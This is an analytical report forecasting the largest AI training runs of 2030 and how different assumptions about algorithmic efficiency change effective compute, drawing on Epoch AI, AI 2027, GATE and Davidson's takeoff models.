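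If algorithmic progress depends on scale, a cap on the size of training runs would be more effective than most policy proposals assume. Forethought cites a draft international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, on the grounds that efficiency improves 3× a year. At that rate, a run at the cap would match one of today's runs of 10^26 FLOP in about four years, but at 1.5× a year it would take more than eleven. Letting runs grow while trying to hold back algorithms would work less well, since larger runs make good algorithms more valuable and easier to notice. A cap on run size would still let research compute grow, and Anthropic's models show how far a developer can get below 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has proposed lowering the regulatory threshold to 10^25 FLOP. If AI systems do the research while compute stays fixed, slower progress at constant scale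 makes a runaway acceleration less likely, though only slightly, according to Davidson. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%, and estimates the actual figure at about 9% and rising.

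## How large could a training run be in 2030?

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 400 times as large as the largest run with a public estimate so far, which took about 5×10^26 FLOP and produced xAI's mid-2025 model Grok 4. Supplies of chips and power have broadly kept pace with the 2024 projections. But companies use only a small share of their compute for any one final training run, so the largest run of 2030 could be much smaller than the hardware would allow.

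### How Epoch AI reached 2×10^29

The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 4× a year up to 2024, when it reached about 5×10^25 FLOP. Six more years at that pace would bring it to 2×10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI examined whether power, chips, data or latency would stop the trend before 2030, and estimated the largest run that each would allow.

| Constraint | What a developer could use by 2030 | Largest run |
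| --- | --- | --- |
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP |
| Power, data centres across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP |
| Latency | Limited by delays between chips | 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

These ranges assume that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can use roughly 10% to 40% of the supply.

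The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. That run took 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed about 27 MW including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

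Epoch AI estimated that one campus could have at most about 5 GW of power by 2030, but a developer could spread a training run over several regions. It projected 90 GW of US data-centre capacity, 60 GW of it for uses other than AI. If the largest AI company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and used 80% of its share for training, it could put 8 GW into a single run.

A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would also need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. In Epoch AI's median projection, 100 million could be available for training. The main uncertainty was how quickly manufacturers could expand memory production and advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory.

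Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer could use all of it once to train a 25-trillion-parameter model, which would take about 8×10^28 FLOP. Images, video and repeated passes through the data would allow larger runs, but nobody knows how much text a second of video is worth, so the range of possible run sizes is very wide. That range excludes synthetic data. Epoch AI speculated that generating enough of it would take about as much compute as the training run itself.

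Latency limits the size of a training run, and adding chips cannot remove that limit. A model must finish one batch of text before starting the next, and within each batch the layers run in sequence, with a short delay whenever chips exchange results. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so at some size the delays alone would take up all the time available for the run.

Epoch AI concluded that a 2×10^29 FLOP training run was feasible, and that power would likely be the first limit, followed by chips. It did not predict whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

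### What later evidence shows

*AI in 2030*, a September 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives a similar figure of about 10^29 FLOP if training compute keeps growing 4× to 5× a year. Such a run would need about 10 GW of power and a cluster costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI saw no clear technical obstacle before 2030 and considered investment the largest uncertainty. Developers might use up public human-written text before 2027, but Epoch AI expected synthetic data, images and video to fill the gap.

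New computing power has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which is within the range the 2024 analysis projected. That analysis projected that the number of chips made would rise by 30% to 100% a year and the speed of new chips by 44%, which together imply growth of 1.9× to 2.9× a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and memory were the bottlenecks in 2025, as the 2024 analysis predicted.

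The power projection from 2024 now looks too cautious. It put the best-supplied company at only about 10 GW in 2030, with 8 GW of that for training. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the company expects more than 10 GW in 2027. Even if that plan slipped by a year or two, OpenAI would pass 10 GW before 2030.

Single sites are growing quickly too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3× a year, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 in Memphis now holds the record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027. It then expects growth to return to the trend,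 with Meta's Hyperion reaching the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028.

Forecasts for individual sites can change quickly, though. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Six months later, Epoch AI's list of expected record holders for that period did not include the site.

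The evidence on training runs themselves is less clear. As of July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the largest runs had grown 4× a year from their mid-2024 level, they would have passed 10^27 FLOP in the second half of 2026. Developers may have done larger runs in secret, although Anthropic says public estimates of its training compute are usually too high. Epoch AI still puts growth in training compute at 5× a year since 2020, but it has little data on closed models after early 2025.

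To reach 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the compute used in the largest training run would have to grow about 3× a year from Grok 4's release. If no run has exceeded Grok 4's compute by the end of 2026, the growth needed over the remaining four years would be about 4.5× a year.

### Companies have other uses for their chips

The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, at only 5×10^26 FLOP, but a shortage of computing capacity isn't the reason. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, 17 times as many as two years earlier. If each sustained 40% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, or about 8×10^14 FLOP per second, together they could repeat Grok 4's run in about four days and complete a run of 10^28 FLOP in under three months.

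OpenAI can't do this because it needs the chips for other work. About half of its compute in 2025 went to serving users, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI researcher Josh You estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 GPUs OpenAI then had, and says that tying up around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

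The competition for chips may get worse. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 analysis that found demand for tokens growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. *AI in 2030* argues that this need not reduce training, because a better-trained model can reach the same performance with less computation per answer, so a company gets the most from its chips by dividing them fairly evenly between training and use. But this argument counts both experiments and final runs as training, so a company could divide its chips this way and still keep its final runs small.

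Reinforcement learning counts towards a model's training compute, so moving chips to it from pre-training leaves the total unchanged. It could make very large runs easier, because much of the work is generating text, which a developer can spread over many sites. The total falls only if the developer finds that a smaller pre-training run followed by reinforcement learning gives a good enough model.

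### Why growth could slow

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data centre typically takes one to two years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors usually want to see the returns from one expansion before paying for the next, so these delays slow growth. Allowing for these delays, Epoch AI expects a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030.

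This slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. The estimate started from growth of 2.2× a year in OpenAI's compute, but the company's compute spending is now growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. Longer delays may still matter later in the decade, when further growth depends on new factories. These delays also affect a company's total compute more directly than its largest run, which can keep growing for a while if it gets a larger share of the total.

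Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs. It considers runs of much more than a year unlikely, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms to overtake one whose run is still going. If runs keep lengthening, they will reach a year in March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. Growth in training compute would then fall from 4.8× to 3.2× a year, unless developers add hardware faster.

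A slowdown that starts in March 2029 would only halve the largest run by the end of 2030. But *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have already settled at around two months. If runs stop getting longer at the start of 2027, the same difference in growth rates would reduce the largest run by a factor of five by the end of 2030. Shorter runs also need more power to reach the same total compute. Without the threefold increase in length, the 2024 calculation gives about 17 GW for a run of 2×10^29 FLOP instead of 6 GW.

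Money has not been the immediate limit. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, much of it guaranteed by suppliers. Most of the debt that Broadcom backed pays 5.75% interest, while investors wanted 8.5% on a smaller, riskier portion without that backing.

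If spending keeps growing, it will become harder to finance. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that spending by five of the largest technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Once they can no longer raise that share, compute growth of 4× a year would require worldwide spending to more than double annually, even as chips get cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

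Developers may also choose to delay or limit training runs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. If this shifts a trend of 4× growth a year by six weeks, the largest run at any later date would be about 15% smaller. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text, so a developer with better algorithms would reach the limit with a smaller run.

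### Two endpoints for 2030

If growth continues, a training run in 2030 could use about 2×10^29 FLOP. At the speed assumed above, such a run would need the equivalent of 48 million H100s for two months, or 11 million for nine months.

A company could do this without giving final runs an unusually large share of its compute. Suppose half of its compute goes to research and development, and a tenth of that half goes to one final run, roughly the share OpenAI used for all its final runs in 2024. The company would need the equivalent of about 160 million H100s in 2030, about 90 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Its compute would have to grow about 2.7× a year until mid-2030, slower than OpenAI's recent 4× a year.

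If growth slows, 10^28 FLOP is a useful illustrative size for the largest run of 2030. That is 20 times Grok 4's training compute and the bottom of Epoch AI's 2024 range for a single campus. If Grok 4 is still the largest run at the end of 2026, reaching 10^28 FLOP would take growth of about 2.1× a year from then. If Hyperion opens as planned, that one site could finish such a run in 2028, in about six weeks with 8-bit arithmetic or eleven weeks with 16-bit.

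Companies' largest training runs could also be near 10^28 FLOP even if chips are plentiful. Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.19 million H100s, could perform about 3×10^28 FLOP in a year. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would use less than about 0.3% of that. If the company with 160 million H100-equivalents in 2030 used the same 0.3% for its largest run, that run would be only slightly larger than 10^28 FLOP. Runs could also fall below this lower endpoint, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP.

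## How much effective compute does each assumption give for 2030?

The largest training run of mid-2030 could have an effective compute of anywhere from 10^28 to 5×10^31 FLOP, measured against mid-2025 training methods, even if efficiency never improves faster than 3× a year. If training compute keeps growing at close to its past pace, effective compute differs only twofold depending on whether the 3× yearly improvement comes with time or with larger runs. The difference is about 23-fold if growth in training compute slows.

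### Five assumptions about efficiency

The projections below were calculated for this report, not taken from a published forecast. They start with a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, the estimated size of Grok 4's, and cover five years. The reference algorithm is the best training method of mid-2025, so the starting run has a gain of 1. By mid-2030 the largest run uses either 2×10^29 FLOP (400 times as much) or 10^28 FLOP (20 times as much).

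If efficiency triples every year at every scale, the gain after five years is 3^5, or 243, whatever the size of the run.

If efficiency grows only when runs grow, the efficiency gain is a power of T, the run's compute relative to the mid-2025 run. In the past, compute grew about 4× a year and efficiency about 3×, so the exponent is ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.7925. The gain is about 115× for the larger run (400^0.7925) and about 10.7× for the smaller one (20^0.7925).

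Efficiency could instead depend on experiment compute, with the same exponent. If experiment compute grows 3× a year, it grows 243-fold in five years, and the efficiency gain is 243^0.7925, or about 78-fold.

A lower estimate uses the rate of 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured in small runs, which compounds to 9.5× by 2030. The lowest estimate assumes that methods don't improve after mid-2025.

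| Assumption | Gain, larger run | Effective compute, 2×10^29 FLOP run | Gain, smaller run | Effective compute, 10^28 FLOP run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency triples every year | 243 | 4.9×10^31 | 243 | 2.4×10^30 |
| Efficiency grows with run size | 115 | 2.3×10^31 | 10.7 | 1.1×10^29 |
| Efficiency grows with experiment compute | 78 | 1.6×10^31 | 78 | 7.8×10^29 |
| Efficiency grows 1.57× a year | 9.5 | 1.9×10^30 | 9.5 | 9.5×10^28 |
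| No gain | 1 | 2×10^29 | 1 | 10^28 |

The highest figure is close to a simple extrapolation of recent growth. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 analysis by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, says effective training compute has recently risen about 10× a year. Five more years at that pace would bring it to 5×10^31 FLOP.

### Why a slowdown separates the two main views

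When efficiency depends on run size, the gain depends more on how much the runs have grown than on how many years have passed. Runs that grow 4× a year take 4.3 years to grow 400-fold and 2.2 years to grow 20-fold. The efficiency gain is therefore 3^4.3 for 400-fold growth and 3^2.2 for 20-fold growth, compared with 3^5 over five years if efficiency triples every year regardless of run size.

More generally, let r be the yearly efficiency gain and M the growth in training compute over the five years. The time-based gain exceeds the one based on run size by a factor of

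r^(5 − ln M / ln 4)

The two views give the same figure if M is 4^5, or 1,024, which means a run of about 5×10^29 FLOP. The larger endpoint is somewhat below that, which explains the twofold difference. For a run above 5×10^29 FLOP, the view based on run size would give the higher figure.

Choosing the smaller run gives up more effective compute if efficiency depends on run size. A run with a twentieth of the compute has a twentieth of the effective compute with a fixed yearly gain, but about 1/215 if efficiency grows with run size, because it also misses most of the gain. The same applies to two companies training models in the same year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that past algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large compute budgets. If they are right, a company with 20 times its rival's training compute has a much larger lead in effective compute than in FLOP.

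The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, gives a rough way to convert these gaps into months of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If effective compute has the same effect, the 23-fold gap is worth about 20 points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so this is roughly 17 months of progress. The twofold gap is worth about four months. Both estimates are probably too high, because the 6.5 comes from comparing models across the industry. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the 6.5 points probably come from the algorithms.

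The exponent of 0.7925 also depends on how fast compute grew in the past. If compute grew 5× a year instead of 4×, the same 3× efficiency growth came with a larger increase in compute, so the exponent falls to 0.68. The gains then fall from 115× to 60× for the larger run and from 10.7× to 7.7× for the smaller one.

Efficiency may well depend on both time and run size. If each accounts for half of the past gain on a logarithmic scale, the gain is 167 for the larger run and 51 for the smaller one, giving effective compute of 3.4×10^31 and 5.1×10^29 FLOP. Even after a slowdown, the result is within a factor of five of the time-based estimate.

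*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the formula min(A, T)·T, where A is algorithmic progress and T is training compute, so better algorithms help only up to the growth in training compute. If A and T both equal 1 in mid-2025 and A triples every year, A reaches 243 by mid-2030. The larger run gets this full gain because its compute has grown 400-fold. The smaller run's compute has grown only 20-fold, which limits its gain to 20, about twice what it gets if efficiency grows with run size.

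Evidence since mid-2025 counts against the strictest version of the view based on run size. That version implies no gain for a developer whose runs stay at or below 5×10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with runs below 10^26 FLOP.

### If experiments drive the gains

If efficiency depends on experiment compute, the gain is 78 for both run sizes, because a company can expand its research without enlarging its final runs. This assumes that the company chooses to keep its final runs small. If a shortage of chips or money limited all of its compute, experiment compute might also grow only 20-fold. The gain would then be 10.7, the same as if efficiency depended on run size.

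Adding human researchers as a second input makes little difference. In Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of AI's time horizon, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% with this input and 50% without it.

The ratio between growth in efficiency and growth in experiment compute matters more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a growth rate of 3× a year for efficiency, researchers and experiment compute, so in its calibration each 1% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by 1%. If researchers and experiment compute both keep growing 3× a year, the gain is 243×, three times the figure in the table. With the ratio of 0.85 that Ho and Whitfill's growth rates imply for OpenAI, the gain is about 107×.

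In the standard equation for algorithmic progress, efficiency growth also falls gradually when growth in experiment compute slows. The figure of 78 instead assumes that efficiency growth drops at once from 3× to about 2.4× a year, the rate it can sustain when experiment compute grows 3× a year. With the gradual decline, the five-year efficiency gain is about 98 if doubling efficiency makes further proportional gains twice as hard to find.

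None of these figures allows for AI doing more of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If these models make each experiment more productive, efficiency could grow faster than we would predict from experiment compute alone.

### The two low estimates

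The 1.57× rate comes from runs of at most 10^19 FLOP and leaves out post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a higher rate for small models, with better algorithms cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5× a year, or 108× over five years. However, a rough breakdown of a similar saving attributed a factor of 15 to cheaper hardware and software tuned to it. If the 700-fold saving includes the same factor, the rate falls to about 1.7× a year and the five-year gain to about 16×.

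For the smaller run, the 1.57× rate and the view based on run size give similar gains, 9.5× and 10.7×. The 1.57× rate assumes that progress is slow at every scale, while the view based on run size implies that it would have been fast if the runs had grown. For the larger run, the view based on run size gives 12 times as much effective compute as the 1.57× rate.

The no-gain case corresponds to Gundlach and colleagues' series of ever larger Transformers, which grows more efficient relative to the LSTM but not relative to today's Transformers. This case is a lower bound rather than a likely forecast, because developers have improved their methods since mid-2025.

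### What if efficiency improves 10× a year?

Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI was that efficiency improves 10× a year once post-training is included. Repeating the calculation with this rate raises the exponent to ln 10 / ln 4, or 1.66.

| Assumption | Gain, larger run | Effective compute, 2×10^29 FLOP run | Gain, smaller run | Effective compute, 10^28 FLOP run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
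| Efficiency grows 10× every year | 100,000 | 2×10^34 | 100,000 | 10^33 |
| Efficiency grows with run size | 21,000 | 4.2×10^33 | 145 | 1.4×10^30 |
| Efficiency grows with experiment compute | 9,200 | 1.8×10^33 | 9,200 | 9.2×10^31 |

For the smaller run, assuming a fixed yearly gain gives about 690 times as much effective compute as assuming a gain that depends on run size. That difference would be worth about 42 points on the capabilities index, or three years of progress at the recent pace. For the larger run, the two estimates differ by less than a factor of five.

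If compute keeps growing, the rate of algorithmic progress therefore matters more to a forecast than whether time or run size drives that progress. For the larger run, raising the rate from 3× to 10× multiplies effective compute by 180 to 410, while switching between the two drivers changes it by a factor of two to five.

For the smaller run, if efficiency depends on run size and the historical rate is 3× a year, raising the rate to 10× multiplies effective compute by 13, while switching to a fixed yearly gain multiplies it by 23. The two changes have equal effects for a run of about 1.4×10^28 FLOP. If the yearly gain is already fixed, raising the rate from 3× to 10× multiplies effective compute by 410 for a run of any size.

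A 100,000-fold gain is easier to judge by what it means for small runs. If it applied at every scale, a developer in 2030 could match Grok 4 with 5×10^21 FLOP, which would take a single H100 about ten weeks at the 8-bit speed assumed earlier. If efficiency instead improved 3× a year, matching Grok 4 would take a thousand H100s about a month. Matching it with one H100 sounds implausible, though Scher's estimates of how quickly developers catch up with existing models imply even faster reductions in the compute needed.

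Available evidence doesn't narrow down the rate much. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5× a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9× to 37×. Over five years, the bottom of that range gives a 28-fold gain and the top a gain of about 70 million-fold.

Different measures of capability also imply very different rates of efficiency growth. If the capabilities index rises 14 points a year and gains 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, effective compute is growing about 8.6× a year. Training compute is growing 4× a year, so efficiency would be growing only about 2.2× a year.

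METR's time horizon implies a much higher figure. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the time horizon rises as the 0.454 power of effective compute. The time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, which would require effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year, with efficiency improving 40-fold. That seems too high to take literally, since the 0.454 exponent comes from two model families released before reasoning models became common. The estimate from the index is probably too low, for the reason given above.

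### How published forecasts treat efficiency

The best-known forecasts differ in what makes efficiency improve, but they generally apply the improvement equally to large and small runs.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, a 2023 forecast of when AI might transform the economy, makes efficiency a function of time. It first estimates how many actual FLOP a developer could afford in each year, from spending and chip performance. It then multiplies this by an efficiency gain, which starts at a historical rate from computer vision, adjusted for differences between fields. The gain slows as it approaches an upper limit:

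A_t = L·(1 − exp(−10^((t − 2022)·r) / L))

Here r is the yearly improvement in powers of ten and L is the limit. With the central values in the model's appendix, efficiency grows about 2.3× a year, and the limit is roughly 160,000. The gain from mid-2025 to mid-2030 is about 67×, which gives effective compute of 1.3×10^31 FLOP with the larger run and 6.7×10^29 FLOP with the smaller one.

At that rate, the limit has almost no effect before 2030. At 10× a year, efficiency would reach the limit before 2030, and the gain after mid-2025 would be about 50× instead of 100,000×. The limit can therefore affect the 2030 estimate more than the historical rate does. This limit came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, so it is weak evidence of where progress would stop. Davidson and Houlden put the limit much higher, at 10^6 to 10^16 times the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

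*GATE* assumes that efficiency depends on how much money society invests in software research, and uses an equation much like the one for experiment compute. Better software makes all existing chips more productive, while better hardware improves only newly bought ones. A slowdown in final runs does not directly slow software progress in this model, so the closest assumption in the table is that efficiency grows with experiment compute.

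AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, treats computing power and algorithms separately. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) counts only actual FLOP and projects a 2×10^28 FLOP run by March 2027, twice the smaller endpoint used here for 2030. It also projected that a 4×10^27 FLOP run would finish in February 2026. That is eight times the size of the largest publicly known run as of July 2026.

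The figures may be high partly because Dean estimated that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024 and only 4% for research experiments. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The two estimates use different categories, since Dean's training runs can include ones that never led to a released model.

In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress to 4 times the human-only rate in the first quarter of 2027 and 10 times in the second. Those six months contain 3.5 years of progress at the human-only rate, which would give a 47-fold gain if that rate were 3× a year. The total compute used to train the leading model grows by only half between March and August. If efficiency depended on run size, that growth would bring a gain of 1.4×.

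AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* explicitly assumes no increase in training compute when it estimates the time between later milestones. Josephson argues that the possibility of such a fast takeoff may depend on whether the key algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they don't, the scenario requires AI researchers to find, very quickly, many methods that suit a fixed amount of compute.

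AI 2027's original timelines model also included a slowdown after 2028. According to *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, the model had compute growing 2.35× a year and efficiency 1.5×, each half the earlier rate. A reply in the discussion describes these figures as quick guesses with little effect on the median forecast. If the earlier rates were 4.7× and 3×, and efficiency gains depended on run size, the slowdown in compute would have reduced efficiency growth to about 1.8× a year. The guess of 1.5× was therefore more pessimistic, although it did not come from a theory linking efficiency to run size.

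*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced that model. It includes research labour, experiment compute and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the model, AI automates coding first and then research taste, but a shortage of experiment compute can limit the benefits. Software contributes more than half of the progress toward AGI in most of its simulations, so its forecasts should be sensitive to any link between software gains and run size. According to the paper, modelling AI's effect on research more carefully delayed the median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years.

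Gundlach and colleagues criticise AI 2027 and *GATE* for assuming that efficiency grows smoothly and exponentially, and that the gains apply equally at every level of compute. The second criticism is stronger than the first. Efficiency growth depends on investment in *GATE* and speeds up dramatically in AI 2027, so neither forecast simply continues a smooth trend. But both apply the gains regardless of run size, which becomes a problem if growth in training compute slows.

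The projections in the tables above leave out the possibility that effective compute will start growing faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2025 METR survey in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that by 2029 effective compute would grow as much in one year as it now does in three.

### Would any of this be enough to automate AI research?

Forecasters have used effective compute to estimate when AI could take over its own development. Davidson's 2023 model divided AI research into tasks and used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the effective compute needed to automate all of them. It also estimated the gap in effective compute between automating 20% and 100% of the tasks. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's original settings put AGI in 2040, but updating them for faster growth in compute and efficiency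 moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures model bases its own estimate of the effective compute needed on METR's time horizon instead of the brain.

Davidson and Houlden's later work for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, supposes that a developer uses 10^28 FLOP to train an AI that can fully automate AI research. This figure can be compared with the table, but it is an assumption, not an estimate of the minimum compute required. Davidson and Houlden use it to estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning.

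Converting 10^28 FLOP to the mid-2025 reference depends on the date of the training run, because a later developer would have better methods. If efficiency triples every year, a run in mid-2028 would be 27 times as efficient as one in mid-2025, so the requirement becomes 2.7×10^29 FLOP. The table compares four possible dates with the projections for 2030 at the original 3× rate.

| Methods used in the 10^28 FLOP run | Requirement with mid-2025 methods | Reached by a 2×10^29 FLOP run in 2030? | Reached by a 10^28 FLOP run in 2030? |
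| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | 10^28 FLOP | Under every assumption | Under every assumption |
| Mid-2027 | 9×10^28 FLOP | Under every assumption | Unless there is no gain |
| Mid-2028 | 2.7×10^29 FLOP | Unless there is no gain | If efficiency triples every year or grows with experiment compute |
| Mid-2030 | 2.4×10^30 FLOP | If efficiency triples every year, or grows with run size or experiment compute | Only if efficiency triples every year |

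The larger run reaches the requirement in almost every case, so the choice between time and run size makes no difference there. That choice does determine whether the smaller run reaches the requirement if the requirement assumes methods from 2028 or later.

This conversion assumes a fixed yearly gain. If efficiency instead depended on run size, any 10^28 FLOP run would have a gain of 10.7, regardless of its date. The requirement would then be 1.1×10^29 FLOP, which a smaller run in 2030 would just reach. With a fixed gain of 10× a year, a requirement based on mid-2028 methods would rise to 10^31 FLOP. The smaller run would easily reach that if efficiency kept growing 10× a year, but would fall short by a factor of seven if the historical 10× rate had depended on run size.

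Several results are too close to the requirement to be conclusive. The 1.57× rate gives the larger run 1.9×10^30 FLOP, just below the mid-2030 requirement of 2.4×10^30. A developer could make up that difference by letting the model reason for longer, which *GATE* assumes can substitute for some training. In its example, using up to 100 times as much compute to run a model has the same effect as a tenfold larger training run. If that held for AI research, it would close every gap of less than tenfold, though each research task would take far more compute.
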